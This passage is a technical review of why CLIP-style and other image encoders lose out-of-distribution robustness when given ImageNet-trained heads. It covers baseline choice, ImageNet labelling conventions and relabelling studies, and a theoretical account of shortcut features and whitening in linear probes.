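In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) measured accuracy after every epoch, not just at the start and end of training. They mainly studied Google's Big Transfer (BiT) models, convolutional networks in three sizes that learn only from labelled images. For ImageNet, they used versions pretrained on JFT, froze the features and trained a head for 100 epochs. The paper calls this fine-tuning, but the BiT runs are linear probes.

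Effective robustness rose early in training, peaked, and then declined. Larger models reached higher peaks. By the end of training, effective robustness had vanished on ImageNetV2, but the largest BiT model kept some of it on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, which the researchers could not explain. A BiT network trained on ImageNet from random weights never rose noticeably above the baseline, so the effective robustness must have come from pretraining.

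Accuracy on the shifted images kept improving while effective robustness declined. For ImageNetV2, Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness against this baseline:

logit(acc_V2) ≈ 0.9225 · logit(acc_ImageNet) − 0.4896

This gradual fading differs from CLIP's losses on drawings and unusual photographs. The BiT head starts with no knowledge of ImageNet's classes and improves on both ImageNet and the shifted images, but its accuracy on the shifted images rises more slowly than the baseline requires. This could happen simply because the last things a head learns from ImageNet help on new images about as much as they do in any other ImageNet model, so shortcuts aren't needed to explain it. CLIP's zero-shot head, however, already classified most of the shifted images correctly, and its replacement gets more of them wrong on four of the five sets. An explanation of the CLIP result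 has to account for these new errors.

The two findings meet on ImageNetV2, where CLIP's accuracy also rises. If we apply the same line to the linear probes that Wortsman and colleagues trained, effective robustness nearly disappears for all four encoders:

| Encoder | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness | Probe accuracy on ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
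| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 62.6 | +7.1 | 69.8 | +1.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | 70.5 | +5.8 | 75.8 | +0.3 |
| ALIGN | 70.1 | +5.7 | 75.7 | +0.3 |
| ViT-H/14 (JFT) | 66.1 | +5.7 | 75.1 | +1.2 |

Like the other models, the JFT model lost effective robustness, even though its accuracy rose on most of the shifted sets. The fall in effective robustness is therefore more general than the fall in accuracy, which depends on the model and the test set.

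The table also helps address whether CLIP's robustness comes from language, because it shows that a model can be far more robust than ordinary ImageNet networks without having learned from captions. Andreassen and colleagues built a zero-shot classifier from a JFT-trained BiT model, again by matching classes. Its ImageNet accuracy was about 5% below that of the best zero-shot CLIP model, but it was equally far above the ImageNetV2 line. They concluded that zero-shot use itself plays a large part in CLIP's effective robustness. The ViT-H/14 is also robust on the other shifted sets. Its zero-shot average over the five sets is 65.3%, about twice that of the ResNet-101, an ordinary network with slightly higher ImageNet accuracy.

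#### Which images the robust models get right

Andreassen and colleagues also asked whether robust models make different mistakes or just fewer of them. They measured the dominance probability of pairs of models, which is the share of images that the less accurate model classifies correctly and the more accurate one gets wrong. It is low between ordinary ImageNet models, which suggests that they find roughly the same images hard. It was higher for zero-shot CLIP and for a BiT model stopped at its peak. After further ImageNet training, the BiT model's predictions resembled those of ordinary models. CLIP's predictions also became more like theirs, though the CLIP probe still differed from ordinary models more than they usually differ from each other.

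About 4.8% of the ImageNet images were misclassified by every ordinary model in the collection. At its peak, the BiT model classified 10% of these correctly (237 images from 198 classes), and zero-shot CLIP about 8%. The researchers looked through all 237 and saw no pattern. If ordinary models failed on these images because they relied on one conspicuous shortcut, such as the background, inspection might have revealed it. A mixture of many weaker cues would be much harder to spot.

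This shift towards ordinary predictions fits CLIP's large loss on ImageNet-A, but it does not identify the cues responsible.

#### What raised the peak, and what failed to preserve it

To vary the conditions with less compute, Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned models on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Their shifted set was CIFAR-10.1, which was collected by repeating CIFAR-10's original procedure. Six networks pretrained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to a wide ResNet, all showed the same rise and fall. Training only the head gave about as much effective robustness as training every weight, and neither the learning rate nor the loss function changed the pattern much.

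That seems to conflict with CLIP's sensitivity to learning rate, but the measurements are not equivalent. Andreassen and colleagues compared whole training curves on a close repeat of the original test set, whereas the 8-point difference in CLIP came from sets that include sketches, sculptures and deliberately difficult photographs. A close repeat may not contain the images on which a high learning rate lowers accuracy.

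The peak rose with more pretraining data up to about 32 million JFT images, then levelled off. The researchers suspect that it levelled off because the number of training steps was fixed. Pretraining on the larger and more varied ImageNet-21k gave a higher peak than pretraining on ImageNet for most model sizes. When a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k was trained further on the standard ImageNet before moving to CIFAR-10, its peak fell by about a point. Training on ImageNet therefore appears to reduce robustness somewhat even as an intermediate step.

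Fine-tuning on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images also gave more effective robustness than fine-tuning on the 5,000 easiest or a random 5,000, but final accuracy was lower than with the random selection. Schedules that moved from easy to hard images during training did not achieve both the robustness of the hard selection and the accuracy of the random one.

Andreassen and colleagues also tested whether reducing forgetting would preserve robustness. As they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. When they mixed ImageNet images back into the training (a replay buffer), the network kept an ImageNet accuracy of 63% but no more effective robustness than without them. Retaining the ability to classify the pretraining images was evidently not enough to preserve robustness in this case. The experiment does not rule out the loss of some other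 knowledge, and results from a small network fine-tuned from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 are weak evidence about CLIP.

### A study in which the linear probe does worst

On CLIP, the linear probe was more robust than end-to-end fine-tuning. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, found the reverse with a ViT-Base pretrained on ImageNet-21k. They adapted the model in seven ways: a linear probe, full fine-tuning, and five methods that train only a small number of weights inside the network. They used DomainNet, which has about 587,000 images in six styles, or domains: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real photographs and sketches. They trained on each domain in turn and tested on the other five.

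The linear probe was consistently the least robust, scoring 61% ± 5% on the unseen domains. Full fine-tuning was the most robust, at 73% ± 2%, and the five lighter methods were fairly similar. Robustness on unseen domains rose with ordinary accuracy, then levelled off and declined only slightly after convergence. Li and colleagues conclude that there is no trade-off between accuracy and robustness to new domains, although they found a clear one between accuracy and robustness to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to fool the model.

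This study differs from the CLIP comparison in three ways. Most importantly, it has no zero-shot classifier, so it can rank ways of adapting a model but cannot show whether any of them made the model worse than it was at the start. Its scores are also the highest reached during training, so a decline by the final epoch would not lower them. Finally, the model had much less to lose from fine-tuning. Its pretraining images were mostly ordinary photographs, so its frozen features may represent a quick drawing poorly, and full fine-tuning on drawings improves those features while a linear probe cannot. CLIP's frozen features already separated most of ImageNet-R's classes.

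The results also depended on the training domain. Models trained on real photographs, the domain closest to the pretraining data, scored 64% ± 5% on the other domains, compared with 73% ± 4% for infographics and 72% ± 3% for quick drawings. ImageNet is a collection of real photographs, so the usual CLIP experiment corresponds to the least favourable of the six training domains.

As in Li and colleagues' results, full fine-tuning beat the linear probe on the shifted sets for ALIGN, by 1.9 points, and for the JFT model, by 2.3. The probe did better only on the two CLIP models, and those runs used the higher learning rate. Freezing the encoder prevents damage to the features, but it does not make a linear probe the most robust option in general.

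### Current models

These experiments usually use CLIP, although it is no longer among the strongest image encoders. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) fine-tuned six encoders on ImageNet. Two were from OpenAI's CLIP, and four were from DFN and MetaCLIP, newer families trained in a similar way on more carefully selected web data. When class names were the only supervision, median ImageNet accuracy rose from 79.7% to 85.8%.

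Like Andreassen and colleagues, they followed each model through training, but they instead tracked how well it could match an image to a description of its class's visible attributes, with the class name left out. In 65 of 72 cases on three datasets of birds and butterflies that the models had not trained on, this ability peaked before the checkpoint with the best ImageNet accuracy. The same happened in 40 of 72 cases on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch. The later declines on the bird and butterfly datasets were small, with medians between 1.2 and 1.7 points, and each case is a single run. Still, the results suggest that newer CLIP-style models also lose some transferable ability while their ImageNet accuracy is still improving.

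There is less evidence for the strongest recent encoders. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that Google's SigLIP 2 was consistently more robust on naturally difficult images than the other vision-language models it tested, while a version of CLIP fine-tuned to resist adversarial attacks often did worse than ordinary CLIP. Because the paper compares finished models, it can't show how much of SigLIP 2's robustness would remain after training on ImageNet. Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned SigLIP 2 on ImageNet, but their method trains the encoder, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a new head.

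No study appears to compare a zero-shot head with an ImageNet-trained linear probe on the shifted sets for SigLIP 2, Meta's Perception Encoder or Meta's DINOv3. DINOv3 learns from images without captions, so it has no zero-shot head unless someone trains a text encoder to go with it. Comparing a zero-shot score from one paper with a probe score from another is a poor substitute, because even on the same CLIP encoder, the probe scores of Radford and colleagues and of Wortsman and colleagues differ by as much as the drop that Wortsman and colleagues measured.

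## How much depends on labels, class names and the choice of baseline

The results so far depend on using ImageNet accuracy as the baseline for effective robustness and ImageNet's labels to judge whether predictions are correct. Zero-shot CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's labelled images, so either choice could make it look less accurate, or more robust, than it is.

### A baseline with two reference datasets

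In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), Shi, Carlini and colleagues tested how much the choice of reference dataset matters. They trained some models on ImageNet and others on about 15 million captioned images from one of two web collections, YFCC or LAION. They also made a test set for each collection by matching captions to ImageNet's class names and holding back some of the matched images.

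In a plot of ImageNetV2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, models trained on YFCC were mostly above the line for models trained on ImageNet, so they looked more robust. When the same ImageNetV2 scores were plotted against YFCC accuracy, the ImageNet models were mostly above the line for YFCC models. A model tends to score lower on a reference dataset that it hasn't trained on, so the baseline predicts a lower score for it on the shifted images.

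Shi and colleagues' solution is to use both reference accuracies, x and y, at once:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

Here expit is the inverse of the logit. The baseline is now a plane instead of a line, and effective robustness is still a model's height above it. For ImageNet and LAION, they fitted the plane to 107 models trained on one dataset or on a mixture of the two. The plane predicted shifted accuracy much better than ImageNet accuracy alone did, raising R² from 0.22 to 0.98 on ImageNet-R and from 0.28 to 0.94 on ImageNet Sketch.

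The table gives average effective robustness, in percentage points, for three groups of models pretrained on LAION. OpenCLIP is an open-source version of CLIP.

| Test set | Own zero-shot models: ImageNet only | Both references | OpenCLIP zero-shot: ImageNet only | Both references | Own models fine-tuned on ImageNet: ImageNet only | Both references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
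| ImageNet-R | 9.5 | −0.7 | 39.8 | 7.5 | −4.5 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 8.7 | −1.1 | 38.9 | −1.3 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| ObjectNet | 4.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 | −1.4 | −4.1 | −2.3 |
| Average | 6.0 | 0.0 | 22.6 | 1.3 | −1.3 | 2.0 |

Zero-shot models have a clear advantage in effective robustness when ImageNet is the only reference, and fine-tuning appears to remove it. That advantage almost disappears when both references are used, and the fine-tuned models are then slightly above the baseline plane on average. The zero-shot and fine-tuned models are not matched before-and-after pairs, since some of the zero-shot models were trained on only part of the data, but the comparison still shows that a fall in effective robustness can depend on the choice of baseline.

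Unlike Taori and colleagues, Shi and colleagues fitted their baseline to CLIP models as well as ImageNet models, which makes the near-zero averages weaker evidence. The OpenCLIP models provide better evidence because they were not used in the fit, and for them 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

Adding a second reference set also partly explains CLIP's robustness, but does not remove it. If LAION contains many drawings, a model trained on it will learn to recognise drawings, and its accuracy on LAION images will partly reflect that ability. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) supports this reading. Changing CLIP's training images altered its effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch but hardly affected it on the natural-photograph sets.

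*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) keeps ImageNet as the only reference, and finds most zero-shot CLIP models clearly more robust than fine-tuned or supervised ones. This does not contradict Shi and colleagues, whose comparison addresses whether CLIP's training method generalises better than its data would lead us to expect. *Interpreting CLIP* measures how well models work on images unlike ImageNet's, whatever the reason, which is what someone choosing a classifier needs to know. A model that was not trained on ImageNet does not automatically lie above the ImageNet line. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found CLIP above it on all seven natural shifts but no more robust than standard models on synthetic corruptions.

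Nobody outside OpenAI can apply the two-reference method properly to the original CLIP, because its training data are private. An invented example shows what might happen to the linear probe. Suppose that replacing the head lowered accuracy on CLIP's own kind of web images from 80% to 70%, and that the baseline were

logit(acc_shift) = 0.5 · logit(x) + 0.5 · logit(y) − 0.25

The expected average accuracy on the shifted datasets would be 73.6% for the zero-shot classifier and 74.2% for the probe. Their actual averages were 73.3% and 71.8%, so effective robustness would fall by about 2 points. The invented one-reference baseline used earlier gave a fall of 15.7 points.

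A second reference would also complicate the comparison between zero-shot CLIP and the probe trained on 16 images per class. The two match on ImageNet, but the probe could be worse on ordinary web images.

So the choice of baseline could account for most of the fall in effective robustness, but none of the fall in accuracy, because the probe loses 4.7 points on ImageNet-R whichever baseline we use.

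### How a classifier can learn ImageNet's labels without learning more about objects

The workers who checked ImageNet's images saw only the class used in the search, not other classes that might fit better, so the label often reflects the search that found the image. A classifier can learn this label convention, ImageNet's own way of applying class names, without getting better at recognising objects.

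Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, describe many such cases. ImageNet has separate classes called "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and both contain sunglasses. Its "tiger cat" class includes striped house cats, South American wildcats and tigers, although "tiger" is also a class. Laptops and notebooks are another pair with no visible difference. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP's zero-shot classifier on ImageNet's training images of both:

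| Original label | Predicted "laptop" | Predicted "notebook" | Predicted another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 35.8% | 44.6% | 19.6% |
| Notebook | 17.2% | 65.8% | 17.0% |

Averaged over the two classes, the classifier chose one of the two words for 81.7% of the images but the labelled word for only 50.8%. Suppose, for illustration, that ImageNet's notebooks appear against plain backgrounds more often than its laptops do. A linear probe can use this by adjusting the difference between the two classes' weights. If the probe still recognised 81.7% of the images as portable computers, but chose the labelled word for 80% of those, its accuracy on the two classes would rise by 14.6 points to 0.80 × 81.7% = 65.4%.

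ImageNetV2 was built by repeating ImageNet's searches, so the background cue would probably work there too. In a set of sketches, the background would no longer help, so the probe would have to guess between the two words. It would get about 41% right, ten points less than the zero-shot classifier if that classifier still slightly preferred the right word. On a dataset that accepted either word, the choice between them would not affect either classifier's accuracy.

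The plain background in this example is also a shortcut, because it predicts the label only in ImageNet. The two explanations overlap, but re-scoring can help separate them. Counting both words as correct removes the gain from learning the convention, but not the gain from using a pasture to recognise a cow, because "cow" is still the only correct answer there.

The 14.6-point gain on one pair of classes would raise accuracy over all 1,000 classes by only 0.03 points. But Kisel and colleagues found 151 classes that overlap, name parts of one another, are near-synonyms or usually appear together. OpenCLIP scored 73.5% on these classes and 86.6% on the rest of the validation set. If learning ImageNet's conventions let a probe reach 86.6% on the 151 classes too, overall accuracy would rise by 2.0 points. This is a rough estimate, because some of those classes may be hard for other reasons, and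 images with several objects also occur in the other 849.

### Evidence from relabelled ImageNet

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels, called ReaL, for the ImageNet validation set. They took candidate labels from six models and kept the original label when all the models agreed with it. For the other 24,889 images, they asked five people whether each candidate was present. An image can have several ReaL labels, and a prediction that matches any of them counts as correct.

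They then tested whether classifiers can guess which of an image's correct labels is the one used in ImageNet. For comparison, they calculated the score of an imaginary "unbiased oracle" that knows all the correct labels for an image and picks one at random. On 253 ambiguous classes, the best ImageNet models beat this oracle. For example, more than three quarters of the images showing a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so the oracle scores only 29.9% on that class, while Noisy Student scores 71.1%.

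Beyer and colleagues conclude that a significant part of the progress on ImageNet came from exploiting its labelling biases. But the oracle is a fairly weak baseline, because it is as likely to pick a small object in the corner as the main subject. A model could therefore beat it by naming the main subject, without having learned anything specific to ImageNet. Testing a zero-shot classifier against the oracle would have helped to distinguish between these two explanations.

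Accuracy also rises at different rates on the two sets of labels. Each additional point on the original labels came with 0.86 points on ReaL among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. Part of this decline occurs because the models make fewer errors on ReaL to begin with, so the same percentage reduction in errors adds fewer points. For example, from a ResNet-50 to a ResNeXt pretrained on Instagram images, accuracy on the original labels rises from 76.1% to 85.4%, almost exactly the same gain as CLIP's probe. Accuracy on ReaL rises from 82.9% to 89.1%, which is a third less, but errors fall by a similar proportion, 39% on the original labels and 36% on ReaL.

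Beyer and colleagues found clearer evidence when they extended a ResNet-50's training from 90 to 900 epochs. Its accuracy on the original labels stayed almost the same, at 76.0% and 75.9%, but its ReaL accuracy fell from 82.5% to 81.6%. When they removed the roughly 10% of training images whose labels disagreed with a strong model's predictions, the same extension raised ReaL accuracy from 82.8% to 83.3%. Training too long on ImageNet's labels can therefore make a classifier less accurate by other people's judgment with little change in its official score. The effect may be smaller for a linear probe, which has far fewer weights to fit.

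*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) also concludes that models gain some accuracy from features specific to ImageNet that people don't notice. But it finds that models with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to make errors more like the ones humans make, which would be surprising if most of their progress came from learning arbitrary labels.

#### Zero-shot and ImageNet-trained classifiers on the new labels

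For CLIP, the most useful comparison is between classifiers that use ImageNet's labels and classifiers that don't. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 625 of the 1,000 classes, mostly leaving out wildlife that only experts can tell apart. They included DINOv3 both with a text-derived head and as a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image from the labels of the 11 most similar ImageNet training images. Like a linear probe, the nearest-neighbour classifier uses ImageNet's labels without changing the model's features.

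| Classifier | Learns from ImageNet's labels? | Accuracy on original labels | Accuracy on new labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 ViT-L with text head | No | 81.0 | 85.0 | +4.1 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-g | No | 84.1 | 87.1 | +3.0 |
| DINOv3 ViT-7B, nearest neighbours | Yes | 84.2 | 85.6 | +1.4 |
| EfficientNetV2-XL | Yes | 85.3 | 86.5 | +1.3 |
| EVA-02 | Yes | 90.1 | 90.0 | −0.1 |

DINOv3's lead with ImageNet labels shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.6, even though the nearest-neighbour version uses a much larger encoder. SigLIP 2 and the nearest-neighbour classifier tie on the original labels, but SigLIP 2 is 1.5 points ahead on the new ones.

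Some of the difference comes from models reproducing ImageNet's labelling mistakes. The DINOv3 text head matched the original label but none of the new ones on 4.2% of images, compared with 5.1% for the nearest-neighbour classifier and 5.8% for EVA-02. On the 1,894 images whose only new label contradicts the original, the text head chose the new label 36% of the time and the nearest-neighbour classifier 27%.

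Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, extended the work to all 50,000 validation images. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show no ImageNet class. A third of the images needed more than one label. SigLIP models gained 2.3 to 3.0 points when scored against the new labels, while classifiers that used ImageNet's labels gained 0.05 to 1.2.

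Relabelling therefore reduces the advantage of ImageNet training by roughly two to three points, which would be between a quarter and a third of the 9.2 points gained by CLIP's probe. The share could be larger, because the original zero-shot CLIP was weaker than these models and made more errors that new labels could turn into correct answers. GPT-4o scored 76.4% on the original labels of the 625 classes, close to CLIP's 76.2% on all 1,000, and gained 6.0 points from relabelling. If zero-shot CLIP gained as much and its probe only 1.4 points, label conventions and label errors would account for half of the probe's improvement.

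These estimates are indirect, since none of the three relabelling studies compared CLIP's zero-shot head with a probe on the same encoder. The new labels may also favour zero-shot models slightly, because Volkov and colleagues' annotators could see OpenCLIP's top 20 predictions while they worked. The labels still contain errors. When annotators in the 625-class study rechecked difficult images on which GPT-4o disagreed with them, they accepted its answer, alone or alongside their own, about half the time.

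Copies of validation images in the training set are a less likely source of the gain. In 2024, Kisel and colleagues found exact copies of 797 validation images there, but each copy had a different label from the validation image, so memorising the copies would lower validation accuracy.

### Class names and class lists

Better class names can also make a zero-shot classifier match ImageNet's conventions without training. CLIP's developers had already rewritten many of the names. With OpenCLIP, changing "sorrel" to "common sorrel horse" raised accuracy on that class from 0% to 98%, because "sorrel" more often means a plant. Kisel and colleagues improved the names further by trial and error. Changing "canoe" to "kayak" raised accuracy from 48% to 100%, because every validation image in the canoe class shows a kayak.

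The kayak example shows how a gain in ImageNet accuracy could lower accuracy on other datasets without any visual shortcut. A classifier that detects kayaks would do worse on a dataset whose canoe class contains canoes. But the effect on total accuracy is small. The five largest improvements from the new names together add only 0.17 points to accuracy over the 1,000 classes. The probe would also learn this convention imperfectly, because most training images in the canoe class show canoes.

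Some shifted datasets have broader classes than ImageNet, so researchers have to pool an ImageNet classifier's scores across the ImageNet classes that fall within each broader one. CLIP can avoid this by building a new head from each dataset's own class names. Radford and colleagues found that doing so raised zero-shot CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly because of gains on a few datasets. Accuracy on ObjectNet rose by 2.3 points, even though its creators designed its classes to overlap closely with ImageNet's.

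A probe trained on ImageNet's classes can't switch to another dataset's class names, so comparing it with a zero-shot classifier tailored to each dataset exaggerates the loss from ImageNet training. On ObjectNet, that comparison would give a loss of 6.1 points. Radford and colleagues measured a loss of 3.8 points between two classifiers that both use ImageNet's class names, so the ability to use new names explains none of it. Pooling could still hurt one classifier more than the other, but accuracy on the two video datasets, which depend on pooling most, changed by less than a point.

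### What remains on the shifted datasets

Label conventions explain why some of the ImageNet gain fails to transfer, but they explain the losses on shifted datasets less well. They could matter most on ImageNet Sketch, which includes all 1,000 classes and therefore all the near-synonyms. In the worst case, if the probe lost ten points on each of the 151 problem classes, as in the laptop example, its accuracy on the whole dataset would fall by 1.5 points, about half of the measured 2.8-point drop.

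The largest loss is on ImageNet-R, where confusing class names should matter least because the dataset was designed to avoid very similar classes. Poor labels are not a good explanation either, because zero-shot CLIP agreed with 88.9% of the dataset's labels. The probe gave a different answer on many images where zero-shot CLIP and the label agreed.

Models are less accurate on renditions even within ImageNet after relabelling, so the difficulty doesn't depend on the original labels. Volkov and colleagues marked 410 single-label validation images in which the object is a toy, drawing or other imitation. Compared with all single-label images, accuracy on these was about 4 points lower for the SigLIP models, 7.3 for DINOv3 with nearest neighbours and 9.8 for EfficientNetV2. The drop for EVA-02 was only 4.2 points, so ImageNet training doesn't always produce a larger drop, and 410 images is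 a small sample.

The shifted datasets also contain wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues estimated the minimum share of mislabelled images from cases where GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 agreed with each other but not with the label. It was 1.5% for ImageNet-R, 2.3% for ObjectNet, 4.4% for ImageNetV2, 5.6% for ImageNet Sketch and 5.8% for ImageNet-A. This method assumes that the two models are as reliable on these images as on ImageNet, which is doubtful for ImageNet-A because its makers selected images that mislead classifiers. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) audited ImageNet-A and found no measurable excess of wrong labels over ImageNet. Wrong labels lower the probe's score relative to the zero-shot classifier's only if the zero-shot classifier agrees with them more often than the probe does.

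ImageNetV2 is the hardest case to interpret. The probe gained 5.8 points there, but Recht and colleagues repeated ImageNet's searches and instructions, so ImageNet's conventions and typical backgrounds should both have carried over. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of ordinary models' accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 to the dataset's larger share of images with several valid labels. Knowing which object ImageNet's annotators would name should therefore be at least as useful there as on ImageNet.

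Scoring CLIP's zero-shot head and its probe on ImageNetV2 with every valid label accepted would show how much of the 5.8 points comes from that knowledge. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) produced the necessary labels and re-scored 57 models, but those models were pretrained on ImageNet, some with extra data, so the zero-shot head and the probe still haven't been compared this way.

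## Theory: why a linear classifier on frozen features would learn shortcuts

Label conventions don't explain most of the accuracy that the linear probe loses on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. A simple theoretical model shows how training on ImageNet could produce a classifier that makes these errors because it relies on shortcuts, and why the loss in accuracy would vary between shifted datasets.

### A cue that helps on ImageNet

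Suppose a head has to tell cows (y = +1) from camels (y = −1) using two features. One is a core feature c, such as the animal's shape. The other is a dataset cue s, such as a green pasture. In ImageNet, each equals the label plus its own Gaussian noise with variance 1:

c = y + noise
s = y + noise

In the shifted dataset, c behaves as before but s is only noise, because pastures are now equally common behind both animals.

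A head that uses only c represents the zero-shot classifier. It puts its boundary at zero, one standard deviation from the mean of each class, and classifies 84.1% of examples correctly on both datasets.

In ImageNet, the log-odds that an image shows a cow are 2c + 2s, so a head trained by logistic regression on enough images gives both features equal weight. The sum c + s has mean 2y and variance 2, so the boundary is 2/√2 = 1.41 standard deviations from each class average, and the head's accuracy is 92.1%. In the shifted dataset, the mean of the sum is y, so the distance falls to 0.71 standard deviations and accuracy falls to 76.0%.

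The fitted head already reaches 92.1% on ImageNet, the highest accuracy possible with these two features, and training on more ImageNet photographs would not reduce its weight on the pasture feature.

The loss depends on how much of the cue's link to the label survives the shift. If s = r·y + noise in the shifted dataset, the fitted head's accuracy there is

Φ((1 + r)/√2)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The fitted head beats the core-only head whenever r is above 0.41. At r = 1 it keeps its whole gain, and at r = −1, where the camels stand on the pastures, it does no better than chance. ImageNetV2 repeats ImageNet's collection process, so r is probably close to 1 there for most cues. The same probe could therefore gain on ImageNetV2 and lose on ObjectNet, as CLIP's did.

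A head can also learn useful features from ImageNet labels. Suppose the encoder outputs a second core feature as good as the first, such as the shape of the animal's back, and the zero-shot head gives it no weight because captions rarely mention it. The fitted head weights the two core features and the cue equally, and scores 95.8% on ImageNet and 87.6% under shift. If the second core feature is somewhat weaker (0.79y + noise), its benefit under shift almost exactly cancels the harm from the cue.

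| Features the head uses | ImageNet | Shifted dataset | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One core feature (zero-shot head) | 84.1 | 84.1 | 0.0 |
| One core feature and the cue | 92.1 | 76.0 | 16.1 |
| One core feature, a weaker second one and the cue | 94.7 | 84.1 | 10.6 |
| Two equal core features and the cue | 95.8 | 87.6 | 8.2 |

Shifted accuracy falls, stays flat or rises, depending on how much the head learns besides the cue. The gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy widens in all three cases. This resembles the results on real encoders, where effective robustness fell more consistently than shifted accuracy did.

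A rise in shifted accuracy is therefore not evidence that a head has avoided shortcuts. In the last row, removing the cue would raise shifted accuracy from 87.6% to 92.1% and lower ImageNet accuracy from 95.8% to 92.1%. The probe on the JFT-trained model gained accuracy on four of the five shifted sets, but that probe could still have learned as many shortcuts as CLIP's.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for linear regression. Each spurious feature in the proof equals the label plus noise, and the size of the noise changes between the training and test distributions. If it changes enough, adding another spurious feature to the regression lowers the expected loss on the training distribution and raises it on the test distribution.

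Teney and colleagues also observed a trade-off when they retrained only the last layer. They froze the features of ten networks that detect tumours in tissue images and retrained the last layer for between one and ten epochs. For nearly every network, the last layers that were more accurate on the training distribution tended to be less accurate on images from a new hospital. The differences on the training distribution were small, and the pattern disappeared when they pooled the ten networks and kept only the last layers trained for ten epochs. Freezing the features does not prevent a trade-off, although they did not identify which features were responsible.

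### Why an L2 penalty favours features that vary a lot

In the cow and camel example, the cue and the core feature are equally informative and equally large. Real features differ in scale, and the L2 penalty in a linear probe makes scale matter. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show this with a change of coordinates. For two classes and centred features x, the probe minimises

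(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ wᵀxᵢ)) + τ‖w‖²

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. Let u₁, u₂, … be the principal directions of the training features and λₖ the variance along uₖ. Whitening rotates the features to these directions and divides each by its standard deviation:

zₖ = uₖᵀx / √λₖ

Define matching weights vₖ = √λₖ · uₖᵀw. The square roots cancel in the class score, so wᵀx = Σₖ vₖzₖ and the first part of the loss does not change. They do not cancel in the penalty:

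τ‖w‖² = τ Σₖ vₖ² / λₖ

Here vₖ is how much the score changes when an image moves one standard deviation along direction k. For the same vₖ, a direction with more variance adds less to the penalty. If two directions have variances of 25 and 1, the first adds a twenty-fifth as much as the second. The probe will rely more on the high-variance direction unless the other one fits the labels sufficiently better. The same algebra applies to CLIP's probe, whose penalty sums such terms over the 1,000 classes.

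The preference for high-variance directions can remain even as the penalty shrinks towards zero. If some linear head classifies every training image correctly, the fitted head approaches the direction of the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest ‖w‖ among all heads whose margin yᵢwᵀxᵢ is at least 1 on every training image. Gradient descent without any penalty approaches the same direction. Since ‖w‖² is again Σₖ vₖ²/λₖ, the max-margin classifier also favours high-variance directions.

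Fitting the head to whitened features removes this preference because every direction then has variance 1. Holstege and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 1,000 training examples. The core feature was almost noiseless and was enough on its own to predict the label. The cue had values five times larger and matched the label in 90% of training examples but only 50% of test examples. The remaining features were pure noise. The ordinary head used the cue to fit most training examples and the noise to fit the rest, so its test accuracy fell as the number of noise features grew. The head fitted to whitened features had nearly perfect test accuracy when there were fewer noise features than training examples, and it was still far more accurate than the ordinary head when there were more.

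They also derive the weights that a whitened max-margin head approaches as the number of examples and the larger number of noise features both grow. With the simulation's values, the formula gives the core feature a weight of 0.97 and the cue a weight of 0.004. Even after allowing for the cue's larger values, the core feature has about 46 times as much influence on the score.

However, whitening would not help in the cow and camel example. It removes a preference based on scale, but the cue keeps its weight because it carries real information about the training labels. If the two features have equal scale and noise of variance 1, the same formula gives them equal weights as the cue's correlation with the label approaches 1.

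Holstege and colleagues ran their real-data tests on three benchmarks with known cues. In Waterbirds, the background predicts whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird. In CelebA, gender predicts whether a person has blond hair. In MultiNLI, a text dataset, negation words predict whether one sentence contradicts another. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and cue that the head classifies least accurately, such as waterbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show that combination.

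Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points over the untransformed features and by 23.6 points over standardisation, which scales each feature separately but leaves the correlations between them unchanged. It also helped significantly on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. The ordinary heads aligned with the highest-variance directions, while the whitened heads aligned with directions of much lower variance, as the algebra predicts.

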